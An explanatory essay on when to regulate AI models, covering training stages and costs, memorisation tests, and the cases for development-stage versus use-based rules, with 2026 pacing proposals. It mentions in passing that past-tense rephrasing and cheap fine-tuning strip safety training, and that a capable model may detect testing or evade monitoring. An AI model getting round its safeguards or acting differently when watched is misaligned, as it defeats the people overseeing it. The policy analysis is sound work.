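# Regulating AI during development or at deployment: when to intervene

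## How a model is built and where a rule can apply

Governments can regulate an AI model at several stages. They can tell developers which data they may use for training, require tests before release, or step in only once people are using the model. Lawmakers and scholars disagree about the right mix, and part of the disagreement is technical. A model can retain pieces of its training data, such as a person's email address or a page of a novel, and it can learn to imitate an artist's style. Regulators can wait if such things are easy to remove permanently after training, but early rules make most sense if developers can keep them out during training and cannot reliably remove them afterwards.

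### From raw data to a released model

Most companies publish little about how they build their models. A useful exception is Olmo 3, a family of language models from the Allen Institute for AI, a research institute. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) released the training data, code, logs and intermediate versions along with the finished models, and reported in *Olmo 3* how long each stage took. Their larger model has 32 billion weights, the numbers, learned in training, that determine what a model does.

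Building a model starts with the data. The Olmo team collected web pages, academic papers and computer code, cleaned them, and removed repeated copies (deduplication). This produced a pool of 9 trillion tokens, from which the team drew a training mix of about 6 trillion. Tokens are the units a language model reads and writes, and each is a short word, a piece of a longer one, or a punctuation mark. At this stage an inspector could search the dataset, and a developer who has to drop a source only needs to filter again, because no training has happened yet. Outsiders rarely get that access, though. In the 2026 system card (the safety document that accompanies a release) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic describes a proprietary mix of public web pages, public and private datasets and text from other models, which it deduplicated and filtered. A reader can't tell from that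 description whether the mix included a given novel.

Pretraining comes next and takes the longest. The model predicts each next token in the dataset, and the training procedure adjusts the weights to reduce the errors. For the larger Olmo model, this took about nine and a half days on 512 chips and then 35 days on 1,024, and two short follow-on stages brought the total to roughly 47 days. Developers save checkpoints, which are copies of the weights partway through training. A checkpoint responds to prompts, so from this stage on an inspector could test the model as well as read its data. The Olmo team published all of its checkpoints. Anthropic tests several of its own for dangerous capabilities during training and has outside evaluators test some versions.

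Changes become more expensive with each week of training. If a developer learns on day 40 that the dataset contains something it should have left out, the sure remedy is to return to a checkpoint saved before the model was trained on that material and retrain from there. If the material runs through the whole dataset, the developer has to start over. At the $2 per chip-hour that Ettinger and colleagues assume, 47 days on the full cluster cost about $2.3 million. Commercial developers face far larger costs. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by over 100 experts and published in February, puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars.

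A pretrained model can continue text but makes a poor assistant. Developers turn it into a better one by fine-tuning it, which means training it further, for less time, on smaller, chosen datasets. The Olmo team trained their model on worked examples, then on pairs of better and worse answers, and then by rewarding good answers, many of which a program could check. This took about nine days, including repeated runs to find good settings, and cost around $440,000 by the same estimate. An inspector has more to compare at this stage because the model exists both before and after fine-tuning, and the developer can redo the fine-tuning without repeating the 47 days of earlier training.

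Once the weights are final, the developer tests the model before release. At this stage, an inspector could examine the same model that the public will get. Anthropic ran most of the tests on Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 itself, and some outside testers also took part. The two products have identical weights but different safeguards. Fable 5.1, the general release, has safeguards that block tasks in high-risk fields such as biology and cybersecurity, and Mythos 5.1 relaxes some of them for vetted users. So some changes at this stage need no training, because the developer can change the safeguards around the model without changing its weights.

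After testing a model, companies often use it internally for their own work before releasing it. The public and policymakers know especially little about models at this stage, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. A company may also never release a model, or release it only to a few users. In April 2026, Anthropic decided against making Claude Mythos Preview generally available because of its large jump in capabilities, and instead used it in a defensive cybersecurity programme with a limited set of partners. A law that takes effect only at general release would not cover such a model.

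A developer's options after release depend on how the model is released. If users reach it through a website or a programming interface, the company keeps the weights on its own machines and can change or withdraw the model. If the company publishes the weights for download, as the Olmo team did, it cannot recall the copies. Either way, complaints, usage records and actual harm provide a new kind of evidence. Developers also keep improving models without repeating pretraining, by fine-tuning them further or connecting them to databases of recent facts. After the first Olmo 3 release, the team continued one fine-tuning run for 21 days on 224 chips. At $2 per chip-hour, that comes to about $226,000, less than a tenth of the $2.75 million the team gives for the original model.

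That price gap explains much of the interest in unlearning, which means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never been trained on certain data. If unlearning works, a developer can answer a complaint with a small update instead of a new pretraining run. A later section covers the methods.

### Three points for a rule, and a separate choice about checking

In *Regulating Algorithms*, Gillis, Nelson and Spiess (2025) name the three possible points of intervention. An ex ante rule applies before training, for instance by forbidding certain inputs. An ex interim rule applies after training but before deployment, for instance by requiring a stress test of the finished model. An ex post rule targets what happens once the model is in use, for instance by penalising a lender whose model produces unfair decisions.

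Gillis and colleagues use a model that approves or refuses loans as their running example, and their scheme needs some adapting to fit a large language model. It treats training as a single step, but pretraining takes weeks and produces checkpoints that someone could examine. A duty to test for copied text halfway through pretraining would fall between the first two points. They concede that iterative testing and small internal trials blur the line between the second and third points, and a company that relies on an unreleased model for its daily work blurs it further. In a companion report to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, researchers keep the standard stages for compatibility with existing rules, but they warn that tests before deployment alone do not predict well how AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision, will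 behave in operation.

*Regulating Algorithms* usefully separates rule timing, the stage of a model's life that a rule governs, from scrutiny timing, the stage at which someone checks whether the developer kept the rule. For example, a law might ban training on patients' medical records. A company trains and releases a model, and nobody from the government looks at the dataset. Months later, a patient complains that the chatbot has printed details from her file, and the regulator demands the training data. The scrutiny comes after release even though the rule governs the stage before training.

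A regulator can check compliance at the stage the rule governs or later, but not earlier, because nobody can inspect the behaviour of a model that does not yet exist. Checking late lets the regulator spend money only on cases where something seems to have gone wrong. Gillis and colleagues analyse the trade-off between early and late checking in an economic model, which is discussed with the case for testing finished models. In the medical example, the drawbacks of checking late are that the patient has already been harmed and the developer has already paid for pretraining. The regulator can also establish a breach only if the company kept a record of what it trained on, so a ban without a duty to keep records might be impossible to enforce.

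The distinction also clears up a common confusion between when regulators inspect a model and what a rule covers. Someone who opposes inspections during training may still support a ban on certain training data, and someone who wants early inspections may want them only to enforce a rule about the finished model.

### Memorisation, extraction and style

Memorisation is a model's ability to reproduce particular training data, usually word for word. Extraction is getting that data out by prompting. Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, calls memorisation a fact about the model and extraction a fact about its outputs. The weights may encode a passage that no practical prompt extracts, so a regulator who sees no copying in the outputs cannot conclude that the model holds no copies.

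In the common test for memorization, the tester gives the model the first 50 tokens of a 100-token passage from its training data and checks whether it continues with the next 50 exactly. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) uses this split, among other lengths. The underlying definition comes from *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Lee and colleagues, 2022). A string is extractable if it follows a prefix of a set length in the training data and the model, given that prefix, produces the string by choosing the most probable token at every step. In the paper's example, the training data contains "My phone number is 555-6789", and the number is extractable if it is the model's most likely continuation of "My phone number is".

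Choosing the most probable token every time makes the test repeatable, but chatbots often sample among likely tokens instead, which can give a different result. The chance of sampling a whole passage is the product of the chances of its tokens. If the model gives each of the 50 correct tokens a probability of 0.9, the test succeeds every time, but a sampled answer reproduces the full passage only about once in 200 tries, since 0.9 to the 50th power is about 0.005. Conversely, if even one correct token ranks second, the test fails, even if the model would sometimes produce the passage under sampling.

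The 50-token length guards against coincidence, since a model that writes good English will produce many five-word phrases that also occur in a given novel without having memorised the novel. Fifty tokens come to about 37 words by Cooper's estimate, and about 25 in the dataset that Carlini and colleagues used, because the ratio varies with the text. Even a match of this length doesn't prove memorisation, because a chatbot given a paragraph and told to repeat it will do so whether or not the paragraph was in its training data. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) therefore ask researchers to run the same procedure on similar text that the model cannot have seen, such as encyclopedia entries from after its training ended, and to claim memorisation only where the training text scores higher than that baseline allows. They would reserve the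 word "extractable" for text that passes this comparison and that the model is also nearly certain to produce within a realistic number of attempts.

Three limits of the 50-token test matter for regulation. First, it requires the training text, so an outsider can run it freely on Olmo 3 but on a closed model can only try passages that the developer probably used, such as well-known books. Second, failing to extract a passage proves little, because a prompt longer than 50 tokens may still extract it. Third, the test's length suits passages better than personal data, meaning information about an identifiable person. A phone number takes up far fewer than 50 tokens, so the test may not count a match even when the disclosure matters to the number's owner.

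A copied style is a different problem. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of a model that trains on enough 19th-century romantic poetry to recognise new poems of that kind and write some of its own. Style here means features that recur across many works, such as a poet's metre and vocabulary or an illustrator's line and colour. The model can write a new poem in that style without reproducing any training item, so the test for matching the next 50 tokens finds nothing. Deleting one poem doesn't remove the style, because all the others that share its features remain. A developer who deletes all of them may lose much else that the model learned from the same pages.

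### The disagreement

Supporters of early rules point to harms that can't be undone and to the cost of retraining a model once a fault is in its weights. Supporters of later rules answer that the same model can do good or harm depending on who uses it and for what, which a regulator can hardly know before training starts. Curl and Rozenshtein (2026), in *Mapping AI Policy*, hold that prevention is more valuable where harm is fast or irreversible, but that it requires predicting harms and tends to restrict too much. Waiting lets lawmakers learn from experience, but people are hurt in the meantime. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls this an "evidence dilemma", in which policymakers who act early may impose useless or harmful measures and those who wait for proof may leave society exposed.

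General arguments of this kind cannot settle where a particular rule should apply. For memorised personal data, the answer depends largely on whether the problem shows up in checkpoints early enough for a developer to act, and whether cleaner data or a different way of training would have prevented it. It depends equally on whether unlearning removes the material permanently or a little more training brings it back (relearning). The answers may differ for style, dangerous knowledge and bad behaviour. The law also matters, because courts may locate the wrong in the act of training, in the weights or only in the output. If the rule should require a check before release, we also need to know whether any existing law lets someone outside the company carry it out, including while the company is already using the model internally.

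## The case for intervening during development

Supporters of early rules want governments to act before a developer has finished a model, and some want action before training starts. "States should intervene early in the process before potentially dangerous systems are developed," David Janků writes in *Why we should regulate AI before development*, an article from the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. He worries mainly about catastrophic risks, but parts of the case apply equally to smaller harms, such as a leaked phone number.

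### Why act before the model is finished

Before pretraining, a developer who wants to drop a source only has to filter the dataset again. Afterwards, the sure remedy is retraining, and developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. There are cheaper repairs, but some are easily reversed or bypassed. *Position* (Biderman, Khan and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which a model's safety training failed after further fine-tuning on harmless data, or when someone put a harmful question in the past tense. Removing a model's safety training can cost as little as $200, according to CFG. If the developer had kept the harmful material out of the dataset, there would be less of it for anyone to recover from the model. This argument is strongest for faults that run through the whole dataset and weak where a simple filter on the model's outputs would be enough.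 Later sections test it on personal data, styles and dangerous knowledge.

Retraining a model doesn't help once other people have copies of its weights, whether the developer published them or someone stole or leaked them. Janků's example is Meta's language model LLaMA, which got out without the company intending it. He also describes a company that finds in its own tests that a new model is dangerous and decides not to release it. The weights still exist, and someone could steal them or deploy the model by accident. To prevent that, the law would have to require good security before training, or forbid the training.

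Commercial pressure is another reason to start early. By the time a model is ready for its final tests, the company has already paid to develop it, and customers and investors may be expecting a launch. If a regulator asks for changes then, the delay is expensive, whereas a company still planning a training run has less to lose. Janků cites Uber's fatal self-driving crash of 2018, before which engineers had disabled an emergency brake because they worried it would make the car look overcautious next to its competitors.

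Competitive pressure begins before launch, however. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement by 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies (those that build the most capable models), describes each company and country as "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the pace of development. Intervening early probably makes restraint easier, but a company that holds back alone still falls behind its competitors, which is an argument for a rule that binds them all at once.

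Finally, those who deploy a model may be unable to fix it. Neither a hospital that uses a chatbot nor a start-up that builds a product on it can inspect the dataset or change how the developer trained the model. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, makes a similar point about catastrophic risks in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He writes that the danger of losing control of a model depends partly on how carefully its developer trains it, and on whether the developer would withhold it at signs of trouble, voluntarily or because the law requires it. His earlier essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), calls for outside evaluators to work inside each frontier company with roughly an employee's access, so that they can assess the training process as well as the finished model. Anthropic has since begun working with such evaluators.

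Janků adds that tests of finished models miss things, because some dangerous behaviour appears only in real use and a capable model may detect that it is being tested. The first point is also a problem for his own proposal, because a regulator who has only a training plan will be even less able to foresee such behaviour than testers who have the finished model. He would avoid this problem by deciding which kinds of system are too risky to develop at all, and he mentions agents that plan over long periods as a candidate. Banning a whole category requires no forecast about any one model, but it also stops the harmless models in that category.

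### "Fix it in post"

In a position paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, Biderman and colleagues make the fullest scientific argument for looking at training. They borrow the phrase "fix it in post" from film-making, where it means leaving a problem on set for the editors to correct. They say AI developers train on huge, loosely curated datasets and then ask how more fine-tuning could remove an unwanted behaviour. Biderman and colleagues would rather ask "why did the model develop this behavior" and how the developer could have avoided it.

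Two of their examples concern race. DALL-E 2, an image generator from OpenAI, produced mostly white men for prompts such as "CEO". OpenAI responded by secretly adding words such as "Black" or "female" to users' prompts, which made the pictures more varied but left the bias in the model. Google Photos, which sorts people's pictures by what is in them, labelled Black users as apes. After years of failed repairs, Google stopped the app from recognising any primates, and it still couldn't recognise a gorilla more than a decade after the original error.

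Both patches reduced the harm that users saw, and a regulator who cares only about outputs might accept them. But Google gave up a working feature to make its patch, and OpenAI's patch applied only to the kinds of prompt its staff had thought to rewrite.

Biderman and colleagues want a science of training that would give developers three abilities, each harder than the one before:

- **Predict.** The developer forecasts a property of the finished model before the training run ends, and ideally before it begins.
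- **Intervene.** The developer notices during the run that the model is heading somewhere bad and redirects it, for example by changing the mix of data.
- **Design.** The developer decides on the desired properties first and then builds a training procedure that reliably produces them.

Developers can already forecast a model's final loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next token, with reasonable accuracy. They do this with formulas known as scaling laws, based on the model's size and the available computing power, and companies use the forecasts to plan training runs and catch problems early. The paper aims to make similar forecasts possible for bias, memorisation and safety. It describes memorisation as one of the more advanced areas, partly because checkpoints give some warning of what the finished model will memorise, which a later section examines.

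Developers are still far from being able to design a model's behaviour through training. For example, a developer might want an image generator to match official US labour statistics on the share of women in each profession. Giving women that share of the training images doesn't produce this result, and according to Biderman and colleagues, no existing training method does.

Biderman and colleagues answer several kinds of sceptic. Some engineers think large experiments, benchmarks and repairs after training are enough as long as systems keep improving. Biderman and colleagues accept that this approach has succeeded, but object that nobody can anticipate failures without a theory, and that a fix that works on one model may not work on a larger one. Others say training is too complex and random for any theory. Biderman and colleagues reply that scaling laws are useful even though they are approximate.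 They are most sympathetic to safety researchers who say people need protection now and cannot wait for deeper understanding. They agree that quick fixes are often necessary, but blame the habit of fixing things afterwards for recurring failures such as jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards. They want a science of training to supplement those fixes.

These replies make a good case for funding the research but a weaker one for expecting results soon, since the successes so far are mostly in prediction.

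### What a regulator would have to add

*Position* proposes no law. Someone could accept all of it and conclude only that governments should fund the research and developers should publish their checkpoints. To justify a rule, a supporter has to show that developers can detect the fault in question during training and do something about it. The supporter also needs a reason to think companies won't do this unprompted, the obvious one being competition. The regulator needs a way to check compliance, such as records of the training data or access to checkpoints. The early rule also has to do better than a later one, after counting its cost to developers whose models would have been harmless.

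The image generator shows why the first step is hard. A regulator could require that women make up a set share of the training images for each profession. An inspector could easily verify that share, but the finished model might still draw nearly all its engineers as men. If the regulator instead sets a target for the model's pictures, someone has to test the model. Until the science improves, many early rules can only prescribe a process, such as keeping records or testing checkpoints. A ban on particular data is easier to justify, because a law against training on patients' records can treat using the records as wrong in itself, regardless of what the model later outputs.

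Regulation also risks writing unsettled science into law. Biderman and colleagues describe tests of whether models are more likely to memorise data that comes late in training. The first experiments suggested that the order made no difference, but later ones with better methods found that it did. A rule based on the first result would have let developers place sensitive data anywhere in the training run.

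### Licences and early risk work

The idea of licensing frontier models owes much to *Frontier AI Regulation*, a 2023 paper by Anderljung and colleagues. They proposed safety standards for the most capable models and discussed requiring a licence to develop or deploy one. If a licence is required for development, the company has to satisfy the authority before it starts. Janků's demand for safety guarantees before development follows the same logic.

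Amodei now supports part of this. In his principles for legislation, quoted in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), he says that companies should complete a risk assessment each time they start training a new frontier model or using one internally. He would also let the government block training that poses an unacceptable risk to the public, under a defined administrative process. This falls short of a licence, because a company could start training without permission unless the government stepped in. He also doesn't see it as a replacement for later rules. He asks for regulation on top of existing liability for harm, and says that complying with the new rules should not shield a company from being sued, in a passage quoted in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

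Eli Lifland, who writes for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, agrees that governments should have the power to block training. He also thinks that contested judgement calls are unavoidable, given the current science of risk assessment. The need for such calls is the main weakness of any approval before training. The authority has to judge a model that nobody has built. Developers can forecast the model's loss better than its other properties, but loss is a poor guide to whether the model will help someone make a weapon.

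*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025), by Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, most of them at SaferAI, describes how developers can do much of their risk management early, without claiming to know how a model will turn out. It draws on practices from aviation and nuclear power. A developer first sets a risk tolerance, for instance a chance of no more than 10% a year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. The developer then works out step by step how such an attack could happen and picks a measurable warning sign, such as a score on a hacking test. Each warning level is paired with a safeguard, which must meet a set standard if the model crosses that level.

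The developer can do all of this before the final training run, and can also forecast then which safeguards the model will need. During and after training, the developer only has to measure the warning signs and look for risks that the plan missed. Campos and colleagues recommend this order because it reduces delay. It also helps counter commercial pressure, because the company commits to its thresholds before it knows whether its new model will cross them.

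The framework's weak point is how it links a test score to a probability of harm. It relies on expert estimates, and nobody has decades of accident data to check them against. The US aviation regulator allows less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Campos and colleagues think regulators should set the tolerance for AI too, through a democratic process, but where there is no regulation, they ask companies to set and publish their own.

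The AI Now Institute's *Regulate AI Throughout the Entire Life Cycle of Development* calls on US states to regulate every stage from data collection to deployment, with independent testing throughout. This closes the gaps between stages, but agencies need enough money and technical staff to follow a model over its whole life cycle, and the institute asks states to provide both.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI did in November 2026

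On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. According to the passage reproduced in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), the company wanted time to improve the security of the weights and the model's alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matches what its developers intend. No incident had prompted the decision. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

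The AI Futures Project disagrees about the size of the effect. Using its model of AI progress, it estimates that the delay pushes back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, which Lifland thinks is slightly too low. The effect is small partly because Anthropic did not stop its other research. But the estimate only covers speed, and Anthropic's stated aim was to improve security and alignment. If the extra weeks prevent a theft of the weights, the delay will have been worthwhile even if the industry hardly slows down.

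Amodei also proposed a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a much more capable new model to improve later ones. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version. Lifland expects the longer wait to postpone the full automation of AI research by about two months. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, ran the AI Futures Project's model with a different end point, superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability), and estimated a delay of 126 days. They say the delay is modest because research continues with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one. Both estimates come from the AI Futures Project's model, so their rough agreement is weak confirmation. Even so, both fall well short of the "extra year or two" that Amodei had hoped pacing might provide.

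On the same day as Amodei's announcement, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, signed by Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, proposed industry-wide limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, quotes the two principles that the limits should evolve and that developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before they pass each threshold.

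OpenAI pointed to perplexity as a measure, which its chief scientist had recommended eight days earlier in Pachocki (2026), *Perplexity and Intelligence*. At each position in a text, a language model gives a probability to every possible next token. The loss is the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so a lower perplexity means better prediction. A model that gave the correct token a probability of one half every time would have a perplexity of 2.

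Jakub Pachocki argues that new capabilities come mainly from better text prediction. He expects "further transformative capabilities" when log-perplexity, or loss, reaches about 0.68 to 0.70. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes his request that developers agree on limits based on perplexity "and other measurements". Developers would not cross a limit until they had reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to the tools that check a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble.

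Perplexity suits a rule about development because a developer can forecast it before pretraining and measure it at every checkpoint. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Jared Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, calls loss an excellent research tool but objects that it leaves out too much, because it doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, the later training that rewards good answers. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news report, gives his examples. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on a capability index. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3 (about 0.876 against 0.902) but also a lower index score (137 against 149).

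Kaplan also objects that companies under a cap could shift the number by changing how they set up the training or format the test. They might also put more effort into reinforcement learning, which the cap wouldn't count and which he thinks could be more dangerous. That would be a serious flaw in any rule that covers only pretraining. Kaplan would combine several measures, including how well a model evades monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research. Pachocki also allows for "other measurements", so they disagree mostly about how much weight to give perplexity.

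Comparing models from different companies is harder still. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's do, which lowers their perplexity per token. Suppose two models each give a word a probability of one quarter. If the first treats the word as one token, its perplexity on that word is 4. If the second splits it into two tokens with a probability of one half each, its perplexity is 2, although it predicted the word no better. A common limit would have to use the same unit, such as loss per character, and the same test text for every company.

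Both companies acted voluntarily, and neither step binds a competitor. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* that OpenAI's limits could also loosen as confidence in safety techniques grows. Downes considers the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) had asked in September whether the industry should regulate itself at all, and observed that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public when Amodei called for a slowdown. To enforce a limit, a government would also need its own access to the models, because each company currently measures its loss with its own code.

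## The case for regulating deployment and use

Many opponents of rules on AI development still want to regulate what people do with a model. Perault (2025), in *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development*, compares AI to a hammer. If someone attacks another person with a hammer, the law punishes the attacker rather than restricting how hammers are made. Likewise, lawmakers don't regulate the protocols that carry email, but anyone who commits fraud by email is still liable. Perault writes for a16z, a venture-capital firm that invests in start-ups that would benefit from lighter rules on developers. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have made a more careful version of the argument.

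### Harm depends on who uses a model, and for what

*AI safety is not a model property* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) uses phishing as its main example, where a criminal sends an email that tricks the reader into opening a harmful link. The email may contain only an urgent deadline and a request to click. The harm is in the linked web page, which is not shown to the model that drafts the email. To rule out phishing, a developer would have to stop the model from writing ordinary business email. Bioweapons raise the same difficulty, because most of the questions an attacker needs to ask are about general biology. Even a model that refused to write anything false could help with disinformation, since a propagandist can ask for accurate summaries of news stories and add the misleading context himself.

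Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that defences against misuse belong mainly outside the model, in the places where attackers use its output. Email scanners and lists of malicious web addresses stop phishing whether a person or a model wrote the message. A company that hosts a model can also review the hundreds of requests an account has made, which reveal far more about the user's purpose than any single request.

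Rules on training affect harmless and harmful uses alike. Curl and Rozenshtein state as a general principle that interventions further upstream are blunter, and they warn that limits on offensive capabilities may degrade useful ones. For example, if a developer removes virology papers from the training data, the model becomes less useful to vaccine researchers as well as to terrorists.

Narayanan and Kapoor admit some exceptions. Sexual images of children are harmful whatever anyone does with them, and they put the output of memorised copyrighted text in the same category. These exceptions cover much of what people want early rules for. A page copied from a novel is a copy no matter who asked for it, and the same is probably true of a patient's medical file. Imitating an illustrator's style fits their argument better, because the harm depends on use. The same picture could be a student's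 exercise or a fake sold under the illustrator's name, and the model can't distinguish between these uses.

Their claim is also mostly about misuse, and they say it applies less to failures such as bias and accidents. Cullen O'Keefe replied in *AI safety is sometimes a model property* (2024) that some safety measures make sense at the level of the model and others at the level of the system or its setting, so blanket statements either way are unhelpful. Jeremie Harris made a stronger objection before a Canadian parliamentary committee, according to the transcript on openparliament.ca. He said that nobody can list all the uses of a general-purpose model, and that a regulator who chases them one at a time is playing a "losing game of whac-a-mole". He limited this to the more extreme risks. A rule about fraud, for example, doesn't need to list the tools fraudsters might use.

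### Early rules rest on guesses

A regulator who acts before training has to guess what harm the model will do. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the general problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). In his best-known wording, quoted in Edge's *What Is Your Favorite Deep, Elegant, or Beautiful Explanation?* (2012), "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen", but by the time the need is apparent, change has become "expensive, difficult and time consuming".

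Collingridge's example was the car, as Croy (1996) recounts in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*. In 1908, governments could easily have changed how people built and used cars, but nobody could foresee the air pollution or the lead in petrol. By the time the harm was obvious, so much else depended on the car that changing it was hard.

Opponents of early AI rules rely on Collingridge's point that a technology's harms are hard to foresee early in its development. Supporters can cite him just as well, because he also thought a technology was hard to control once it was widely used. A regulator who waits may find that hospitals already depend on a model, or that thousands of people have downloaded its weights.

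Collingridge's own answer was to favour decisions whose mistakes people can discover quickly and undo easily. Genus and Stirling (2018), in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, add that he wanted to keep several technical options open so that society would not rely on any one of them. For AI, this suggests that a developer should offer a new model through its own servers, where it can still withdraw the model, before publishing the weights.

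Croy objects that flexibility costs money, and nobody can judge how much to spend on it without some idea of how bad the mistakes will be. He also doubts that regulators are usually as ignorant as Collingridge supposed. The electric car was a new product in 1990, but its effects were much easier to forecast than those of the car in 1908. A new language model is more like the electric car, because earlier models have reproduced phone numbers and pages of books, and a regulator can expect the next one to do the same. The argument that regulators can't foresee a technology's effects is much stronger for abilities that no earlier model has had.

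### What existing law covers

A government that regulates use can start with laws it already has. Perault points out that the laws against fraud, civil rights violations and deceptive trade make no exception for people who use AI. He would fund enforcement, such as technical training for prosecutors, before passing new laws. Tech Policy Press' *The US Must Prioritize Use Case AI Regulation* gives the example of HIPAA, the US health privacy law, which predates the wide use of algorithms in medicine but still governs how AI tools handle patients' data.

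New rules can follow the same pattern. The US Federal Trade Commission's ban on fake product reviews does not apply to the makers of models that can write them. *Why the DEFIANCE Act and FTC Ban on Fake Product Reviews Take the Right Approach to Regulating AI* argues that this is the right choice because a model could hardly distinguish a spammer from a real customer who wants help with a review. In *SB-1047 will stifle open-source AI and decrease safety* (Howard, 2024), the AI researcher Jeremy Howard asks lawmakers to focus on high-risk areas such as healthcare, criminal justice and critical infrastructure.

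However, some existing laws also apply to development. Clearview AI built a facial recognition database by collecting billions of images from sites such as Facebook. Curl and Rozenshtein report that a lawsuit alleging this broke Illinois's biometric data law and other states' privacy laws ended in a $50 million settlement. The complaint was about how the company gathered the data, which happened before any police force searched it. So the claim that existing law is enough doesn't always support leaving development alone.

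Liability is also limited because a company can't pay more than it has, which economists call the judgment-proof problem. Suppose a company worth $1 billion runs a 1 in 1,000 risk each year of causing $50 billion in damage. The expected harm is $50 million a year, but the company can lose only $1 billion, so its expected payment is $1 million a year. A precaution that removed the risk for $5 million a year would benefit society, but the company would save money by skipping it. Compulsory insurance would reduce the gap, but it would be a rule that applies before the harm. The problem hardly arises for a leaked phone number, because almost any developer can afford the damages.

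Deciding who should pay for misuse is also difficult. Howard, quoted in Willison (2024), argues that the creator of a model can no more guarantee harmless use than the developer of a web browser can. He thinks that if creators were liable anyway, only big businesses with well-funded legal teams could build such tools. Narayanan and Kapoor believe developers should morally bear some of the cost of misuse, but admit that nobody yet has a good way to allocate it in law.

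Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that rules on use can be "just as onerous" as rules on models, and are often much more so. Their examples are the EU AI Act and the US state bills modelled on it. The burden falls first on the businesses that would use AI, which may then decide not to adopt it. By their count, only five to ten US companies develop frontier models, so a rule on development involves far fewer organisations than one that covers every bank and hospital.

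### The power to approve

A government that can forbid training runs can also misuse that power. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, set a higher bar for measures that act on anticipated harm, restrict people who did not cause it, or bypass normal lawmaking. They worry that such powers grow. A government trying to stop dangerous capabilities from spreading would first license releases, then restrict open-weight models (those whose weights anyone can download), and perhaps then limit what researchers may publish. In the 1990s, the US government treated encryption software as a dangerous export and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. Courts and later administrations rolled back the restrictions, and encryption now protects online banking.

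In June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions* (2026). The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets for AI policy* (2026) argues that the case shows American developers that, until Congress acts, the government can suspend their flagship products with little warning. Because the government acted against finished models, moving regulation from training to deployment would not have protected Anthropic, but published criteria and a right of appeal might have.

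Critics also worry that approval favours large companies. Perault argues that a big developer can put dozens of lawyers and engineers on compliance, while a start-up cannot. *Contra Kitchen Sink AI Regulation* makes the same complaint about a US government report that proposed accountability at every stage, and emphasises the cost to small companies that adapt existing models. The paper supports rules only on end use and training data, so it still accepts some intervention before training.

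One fear about regulating AI development is regulatory capture, in which an industry's leaders shape the rules to suit themselves. Howard's objection is broader. In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), he defends open development because it lets more people find and counter threats, and he prefers rules on high-risk applications that make those most responsible for harm liable. Platformer's *The case for a little AI regulation* argues that not every safety rule is regulatory capture. Lawmakers can also exempt small developers. For example, California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill on frontier models, eventually included a condition that a covered model cost at least $100 million in computing to train.

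### Capability added after pretraining

Another argument for regulating deployment and use is technical. A check on pretraining examines the model's weights, but much of what people can do with an AI system now comes from things companies and users add afterwards.

One addition is longer reasoning. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, a model it had trained by reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. Ball and Ramakrishnan note that the same model reliably does better on many tasks when it reasons for longer. The operator lets the model write more intermediate steps without changing its weights.

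Operators can also run a model many times and keep the best result. If a model solves a problem with probability *p* on each independent attempt, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. With a 5% chance per attempt, 50 attempts give about a 92% chance of at least one success. Repeated attempts help only if someone can recognise the right answer, for example by running tests on a computer program.

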